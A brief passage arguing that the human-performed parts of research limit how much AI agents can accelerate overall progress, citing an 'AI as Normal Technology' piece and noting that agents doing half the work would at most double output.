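The parts of research that people still do limit how much AI can speed up the whole. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of Kirgis's team argue that even making some parts a hundred times faster might speed up overall progress only a little. If agents did half of the work, the same number of researchers could at most double their output.
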